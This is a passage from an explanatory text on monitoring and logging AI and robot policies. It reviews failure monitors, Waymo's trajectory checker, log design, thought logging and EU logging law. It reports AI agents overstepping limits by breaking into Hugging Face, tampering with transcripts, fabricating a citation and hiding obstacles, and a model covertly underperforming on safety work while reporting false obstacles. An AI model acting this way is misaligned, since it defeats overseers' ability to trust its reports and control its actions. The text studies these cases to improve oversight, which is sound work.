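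Sentinel's fast check is guaranteed to keep the false-alarm rate below a chosen limit if new successful runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold. A lower limit requires more successful runs for setting the threshold. The chair test used ten, and even a threshold at the highest of their ten scores allows a false alarm in about one successful run in 11. A guarantee about missed failures would require examples of failed runs.

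The fast check has done much worse on some newer policies. In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) applied it to the vision-language-action model π₀.₅ and got an AUROC of 0.48 in simulation, slightly below chance. They used the check without the vision-language model, so they did not test the whole of Sentinel, but their result shows that a policy can act consistently and still fail.

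Bhardwaj and colleagues read progress from the policy's own activations instead. They trained a linear probe on successful runs to predict the share of the task that remains, which falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. The monitor compares the probe's reading with the share that should remain at time t if successful runs last μ seconds on average:

lag = reading − (1 − t/μ).

Suppose successful runs last 20 seconds. After 12 seconds, 0.4 of the task should remain. If the probe estimates that 0.7 remains, the robot is 0.3 behind schedule, and the monitor raises an alarm if this gap exceeds its threshold. The probe takes 0.026 milliseconds, compared with about 550 for Robometer, a 4-billion-parameter model that estimates progress from video.

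In simulation, the probe distinguished failed runs from successful ones with an AUROC of 0.909. At a 5 percent false-positive rate, it detected 64 percent of failures by the end of the run, but only 19 percent by the halfway point and none in the first quarter. Even a very fast monitor can therefore warn late, because a lag takes time to build up.

The results on a real robot are harder to judge. Bhardwaj and colleagues report that the probe's average AUROC for picking out the failed moments within runs is 0.78, higher than any competing method's. But the six task scores they list for it average 0.72, and by the same calculation a competing method, FAIL-Detect, averages 0.76. The probe scored only 0.26 on pouring coffee beans, where a failure may be a few spilled beans that hardly change the image.

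### Warning before the action

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) tries to anticipate failures with a two-part monitor. A detector scores the current camera images for signs of failure. A predictor uses those images and the policy's newly proposed actions to estimate what the situation will look like afterwards, then scores that estimate in the same way. The monitor raises an alarm if either score is too high. Unlike Sentinel's fast check and the progress probe, it needs failed runs for training.

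The researchers tested whether the predictor uses the proposed actions by replacing them with actions from another run of the same task. The predictor's balanced accuracy, the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates, fell from 76 to 67 percent, so its predictions depended on the actions as well as the scene.

Across four simulated settings, ReAP's balanced accuracy averaged 80 percent. In failed runs, its first alarm came an average of 41 percent of the way through, counting a missed failure as 100 percent. It had the best combined score for accuracy and earliness in all four settings and in two of three tasks on a real robot. SAFE, a classifier that reads the policy's activations, did better on the third task, folding cloth.

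The predictor adds about 14 milliseconds to the 67 the policy needs to propose a sequence of actions. That is fast enough to hold back a whole sequence before the robot starts it, whereas Sentinel's fast check took 224 milliseconds in the same comparison because it has to sample the policy repeatedly. In the real-robot tests, however, Liu and colleagues recorded the alarms but did not use them to change the robot's actions, so the tests do not show how many failures the alarms would have prevented.

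| | Accuracy | First alarm in failed runs | Added time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel (20 real runs) | 100% detected, 10% false alarms | 9.6 s | 14.0 s for the slow part |
| Progress Probes (600 simulated runs) | 64% detected, 5% false alarms | 60% of the way through, leaving out misses | 0.026 ms |
| ReAP (four simulated settings) | 80% balanced accuracy | 41% of the way through, counting misses as 100% | 14 ms for the predictor |

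The three monitors were tested on different tasks and policies, so the table cannot be used to rank them. Their warning times are not directly comparable either, because leaving out missed failures makes a monitor look faster.

A monitor is useful only if someone or something can act on its alarms. *RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) connects its monitor to a system that tries to recover from failures. The monitor uses only the instruction and the camera images to identify the current stage of the task, any failure and whether the task is complete. The combined system completed 39 of 40 simulated tool-sorting trials and 35 of 40 real trials of packing reels, and the researchers saw no false alarms that triggered a recovery. The completion rates depend on the robot's skill as well as the monitor, so they do not measure how reliably the monitor detects failures.

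### A second system checks the car's path

Waymo's driverless taxis use fast and slow components and a separate check. *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a fast encoder that combines camera, lidar and radar data for rapid reactions, and a slow vision-language model for more complex reasoning about a scene. Both help the car decide how to drive, so the slow model is part of the policy rather than its monitor.

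Waymo (2026) says in a blog post that an independent layer on board the car checks every trajectory after the driving system proposes it. The company contrasts this with a design in which one network turns camera images directly into steering, which leaves no proposed trajectory to check. A trajectory also gives the monitor more time than a steering command would, because it covers movements the car has not made yet.

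Waymo describes the layer as AI-based, so it differs from the small, fully analysed check in Simplex. A learned checker can use information that is hard to put into a formula, such as what a cyclist is likely to do next. But it can make mistakes in unfamiliar scenes, and it may fail in the same situations as the planner if both learned from similar driving data.

These descriptions come from a company with an interest in reassuring the public. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) reports that Waymo published the 2025 account after a few deadly incidents involving pets. To judge the checking layer, an outsider would need to know how often it rejects dangerous paths, how often it rejects safe ones, and what the car does after a rejection.

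## What can logs establish after a policy has acted?

A monitor that is too slow to stop an action can still examine it afterwards if there is a log. For the bank's loan classifier, a useful log entry needs only the applicant's details exactly as the classifier received them, the version of the classifier, its decision and the time. An agent built on a language model needs a longer log, because it acts many times and each result can change what it does next.

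| What the log records | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Inputs, including instructions the user doesn't see | What information the policy had |
| Model version | Which policy acted, and which one to test again |
| Sampling settings | How far chance could have affected the action |
| Reasoning text | What the model wrote before it acted |
| Tool calls | Which commands it issued |
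| Results | What happened, and what the model could have known about it |
| Times | Whether approval came before the action that needed it |

Sampling settings matter because software usually picks each token at random, giving likelier tokens a better chance. A setting called temperature, T, controls how strongly it favours them. If only two tokens are possible and the model scores them s₁ and s₂, the software picks the first with probability

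1 / (1 + e^(−(s₁ − s₂)/T)).

If a softmax policy chooses between two actions whose scores differ by 1, it picks the higher-scoring one 73 percent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88 percent of the time at 0.5. If the log omits the temperature, an investigator can't tell from the scores how unlikely a bad choice was.

### The system's record and the policy's account

The software that runs an agent can record each command as the command runs. The agent's closing summary is its own account of what it did. If the software recorded that a test failed but the agent wrote that it passed, an investigator should normally rely on the software's record.

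Such mismatches can affect whether a developer releases a model. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI dropped a release planned for October 2026, partly because the model had not been honest with testers about what it had and hadn't done.

An agent can also fabricate evidence that looks independent. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes an agent that had to name lakes above a certain size and cite a web page. It found the right answers but couldn't give the citation, so it uploaded its answer to the internet and cited that. Anyone who followed the link would have found a page that agreed with the agent, but a log of the upload would show that the agent had written the page itself.

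The system's own record is reliable only if the policy can't alter it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, which evaluates AI models, found that some of the agents had made their transcripts show a different command from the one they ran. This affected parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated, always on a small scale. A developer therefore needs to record commands outside the environment the agent controls.

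Even an unaltered log covers only what the logging software observes. An entry that reads "run cleanup.py" shows that the agent started a script, but not which files the script deleted.

### Running the policy again

An investigator can replay the loan classifier exactly. With the same version and the same file, it always returns the same decision.

Language models are harder to replay. Even with the same text, version, settings and random numbers, the output may differ, because computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). The order in which the hardware adds numbers can depend on how many other requests it is handling. If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the software picks, and the model then generates the rest of its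 output from different text.

The agent's surroundings are harder still to reproduce. A website may have changed, and a deleted file is gone. The investigator can give the agent the recorded results instead, but only while it issues the same commands, because the log has no results for new ones.

Repeated runs are often more useful than an exact replay. Suppose an agent deleted a database after reading a note that said "clear out old data". The investigator restarts the agent just before the deletion, 200 times with the note and 200 times without. It deletes the database in 30 percent of the runs with the note and 5 percent of the runs without. If the note never prevents a deletion, it caused about five in six of the deletions that occurred when it was present, but the investigator still can't tell whether it caused the original one.

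Developers can also use old logs to test a new model. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes OpenAI's "deployment simulation", in which researchers take real conversations with an earlier model and let the new one respond instead. In about one in 400 coding tasks from OpenAI's employees, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. The requests are more realistic than invented tests, but the users wrote their later messages in reply to the earlier model.

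### Why developers seldom keep activations

Activations take up far more space than text. Take a model with 100 layers and 10,000 numbers in its residual stream, each stored in 2 bytes. One copy of the stream per layer comes to

100 × 10,000 × 2 = 2 million bytes

for every token. A run of 100,000 tokens would fill 200 gigabytes, while its text would take up less than one megabyte.

Developers also have little need to keep the activations if they have the complete text and the same weights. Feeding the recorded text back through the network recomputes the activations, apart from small rounding differences. The software doesn't pick any tokens during this run, so it can't diverge from the recorded text. An investigator can then apply a probe or the Jacobian lens months later.

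This fails if the developer has deleted the old weights or logged only part of the text. Any temporary change to the activations, such as Lindsey's injection of concepts into Claude, would also be missing unless someone had recorded it.

### Work that went badly for no visible reason

A complete log may still contain nothing that looks wrong. In August 2026, OpenAI researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra was doing poor work on safety and alignment tasks. It added unnecessary prerequisites, gave up on solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had created. One project made no progress for days until the researcher switched to another model.

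OpenAI published its findings in November and called the behaviour covert underperformance. In most of the affected sessions, the chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform, and Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment. Monitoring may also miss the behaviour in customers' sessions, since OpenAI uses a parallel monitoring system for Astra's work with tools outside the company.

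OpenAI therefore built pairs of programming tasks, which IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* describes. Both tasks in a pair used technically identical code. Researchers changed only the names of variables and functions, the comments and the documentation, so that one task looked like safety research and the other like research on making AI more capable. They then scored Astra's work against a list of requirements it could not see.

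Astra met about 10 percent of the requirements under the safety framing and 16 percent under the capabilities framing. GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference. OpenAI then removed runs in stages to see which ones accounted for Astra's gap:

| Runs included | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All | 6 |
| Without explicit refusals | 5 |
| Also without chains that state a decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
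| Also without chains that express even brief ethical doubt | 0.75 |

A monitor looking for stated decisions to withhold help would therefore have missed most of the effect. Ethical doubt is a better warning sign, but the last row does not prove that doubt caused the poor work. Doubts may arise mostly on difficult or sensitive tasks, so removing the runs that express them would also change the mix of tasks in each group.

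The comparison worked because it is hard to infer the cause of a poor result from a single run. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and Astra meets two of them. If it meets each requirement independently, two successes are only about 1.4 times as likely at a 10 percent success rate as at a 16 percent rate, so the result could easily come from normal effort. With 100 such runs under each framing, a 6-point gap would have a 95 percent confidence interval of about 4 to 8 points, so chance alone would be a poor explanation for the gap.

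The matched tasks show that the framing lowered Astra's average performance, but not which runs it affected. Nisbett and Wilson likewise could not tell which of their shoppers had been affected. Someone also has to suspect the cause before building the pairs. At OpenAI, the researchers who suspected it had found that their work was going unusually badly.

OpenAI also looked for the behaviour in its employees' everyday coding requests. In 0.25 percent of safety and alignment requests and 0.11 percent of capabilities requests, Astra's chain of thought contained a decision to withhold help without telling the user. These figures may be lower bounds because they include only decisions the model wrote down.

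Astra's motive is less certain than the effect. OpenAI's simplest explanation is excessive caution, and an instruction to be careful did widen the gap by 50 percent. OpenAI found no evidence in a large collection of chains of thought that Astra was hiding its abilities or strategically obstructing safety research, but it could not rule out motives that did not appear in them.

According to IT之家, the gap was almost zero when the model was tested early in Astra's reinforcement learning, and it grew to 6 points in later tests. In certain tests, one of the graders used in that training rated quietly reducing help above both refusing openly and doing the whole task. OpenAI could not establish that this grader caused the behaviour.

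### Obstacles missing from the final report

GPT-6 Astra sometimes reported obstacles that did not exist. Citing OpenAI's system card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when describing their work, an omission called blocker deception. They performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests. An action log provides a way to check for blocker deception.

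Suppose a user asks an agent to test a program on 10,000 customer records. The program runs out of memory, so the agent tests it on 100 records and reports that the program passed its tests. A reviewer could proceed as follows:

1. Search the tool results for errors, failed commands and steps the agent abandoned. Here she finds the memory error and the smaller test.
2. Confirm that the error message was in the text the model received before it wrote its report. In a long session, the software may have cut earlier results to save space.
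3. Check whether the report mentions the error or the smaller test.
4. Judge whether leaving them out would mislead the user.

The reviewer has to start from the log and look for what the report leaves out. Checking each sentence of the report against the log would not be enough, because the program did pass the tests that the agent ran. The second step matters because an omission can't be deliberate if the model never received the error. The fourth step requires judgement, because a report doesn't need to list every mistyped command.

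Developers can ask for a more structured self-report, such as the confession described in OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest*. After answering, the model must list every instruction its answer should have followed, say whether it followed each one, and point out anything it was unsure about. During training, a separate reward model scores the confession alone. In the example, the agent would have to state whether it had tested 10,000 records, which is easier to check than a general claim of success. But the confession is still the policy's own account, so a reviewer would need the log to check whether it was true.

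### What METR could infer about motives

METR's investigation shows how much investigators can learn about motives from records of both actions and reasoning. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had access to more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with full chains of thought.

The agents were doing security exercises called ExploitGym, and many had tasks that an error had made impossible. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, not to steal the answers. They had already found a way to produce the answers themselves, but they believed the program would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained improperly.

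That belief was false, since METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented such a check. From the agents' actions alone, it would be hard to explain why they went to so much trouble for answers they already had, but their messages and reasoning revealed the belief behind it. In the transcripts, agents also recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined anyway, which is evidence against a simple misunderstanding of the rules.

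Evidence of this kind is stronger when many agents give the same reason and act on it. The agents organised large projects around deceiving the scoring program, so METR did not have to rely on one agent's explanation of itself. But some conclusions remained uncertain:

- A small fraction of the relevant messages and activity was missing from the data, and METR had to reconstruct the times of messages.
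- The investigators could not read everything, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. One classifier was especially poor at separating attempts to fool the scoring program from attempts to alter logs.
- They at first took a name that appeared throughout the messages for a stage of a project. On their third visit they learned that it belonged to an agent.
- In a random sample of 30 runs, 9 had received work that traced back to one coordinating agent. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 49 percent.

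Outsiders also have to trust the investigators to some extent, because OpenAI could remove non-public information and allowed only thirty direct excerpts from the chains of thought. METR states that the redactions it did not disclose removed nothing important to its conclusions.

The logs also could not show why the models had come to behave this way, because OpenAI had excluded earlier incidents during training from the investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions METR wants a fuller inquiry to answer, such as whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Answering the first question requires training records, and answering the second requires new experiments because a log covers only the circumstances that occurred.

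### A log of beliefs and goals

METR had to infer the agents' beliefs and desires from what they wrote. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers proposes recording such states directly through thought logging. This method would use facts about an AI system's computation, and perhaps its surroundings, to list the system's current propositional attitudes. A propositional attitude is a stance towards a statement, such as believing that it will rain or wanting it to.

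The Decoder's *Philosopher David Chalmers* gives a sample log for a chess program. The log lists the goal of winning, 80 percent confidence that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. Chalmers suggests also recording the justification for each attitude (reason logging) and the parts of the system that produced it (mechanism logging).

A monitor needs to know the model's stance toward the concepts it represents, but a list of active concepts doesn't show this, as with "fake" in the J-lens readouts. For example, if representations of an ethnic group and of loan refusals are both active in a bank's model, the model may represent the fact that banks often refuse loans to that group, or it may have the goal of refusing them.

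A complete thought log is probably impossible, because a system may have infinitely many attitudes. Someone who believes that 8 is greater than 5 presumably also believes that 9 is, that 10 is, and so on. Chalmers therefore allows partial logs, which might cover only the attitudes that are active at the time or especially important.

It is also unclear what makes an activation pattern a belief about something in particular. Chalmers draws on two principles: a pattern represents whatever it reliably accompanies in the world, and its content depends on how the system uses it. These principles can assign different contents to the same pattern. For example, a pattern in the loan classifier might accompany settled households perfectly in the bank's files, while the classifier uses it only to approve loans. A thought log could then contain "this household is settled" under the first principle or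 "this applicant will repay" under the second.

Existing tools cover only parts of the task. According to The Decoder, Chalmers thinks probes and causal tracing, which locates where a network stores a fact, are largely limited to belief-like states. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations into separate features, extracted more than 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, but these mostly correspond to concepts rather than complete statements. Natural language autoencoders produce sentences, but many of the details in those sentences are false.

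Each line of a thought log would also be an interpretation that might be wrong, unlike a command log, in which software records the commands it carried out. Researchers would have to test these interpretations with causal interventions, as they do for probes. If Astra's poor work on safety tasks involved no represented decision to do less, even an accurate thought log would not record one.

### What European law requires

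Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, including those that assess whether people should get credit, to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. The article specifies minimum contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Those logs must include details such as the start and end of each use and the input that produced a match.

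Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that supply and use these systems to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. Six months would often be too short to find out whether a borrower repaid. Banks must keep these logs as part of the records that financial law already requires.

These duties do not apply yet because an amending law postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products other EU safety laws cover.

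Article 55 sets a separate duty for companies that supply the most capable general-purpose models, those the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Since August 2025, these companies have had to document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Neither this duty nor Article 12 expressly requires anyone to keep a model's chain of thought or activations.
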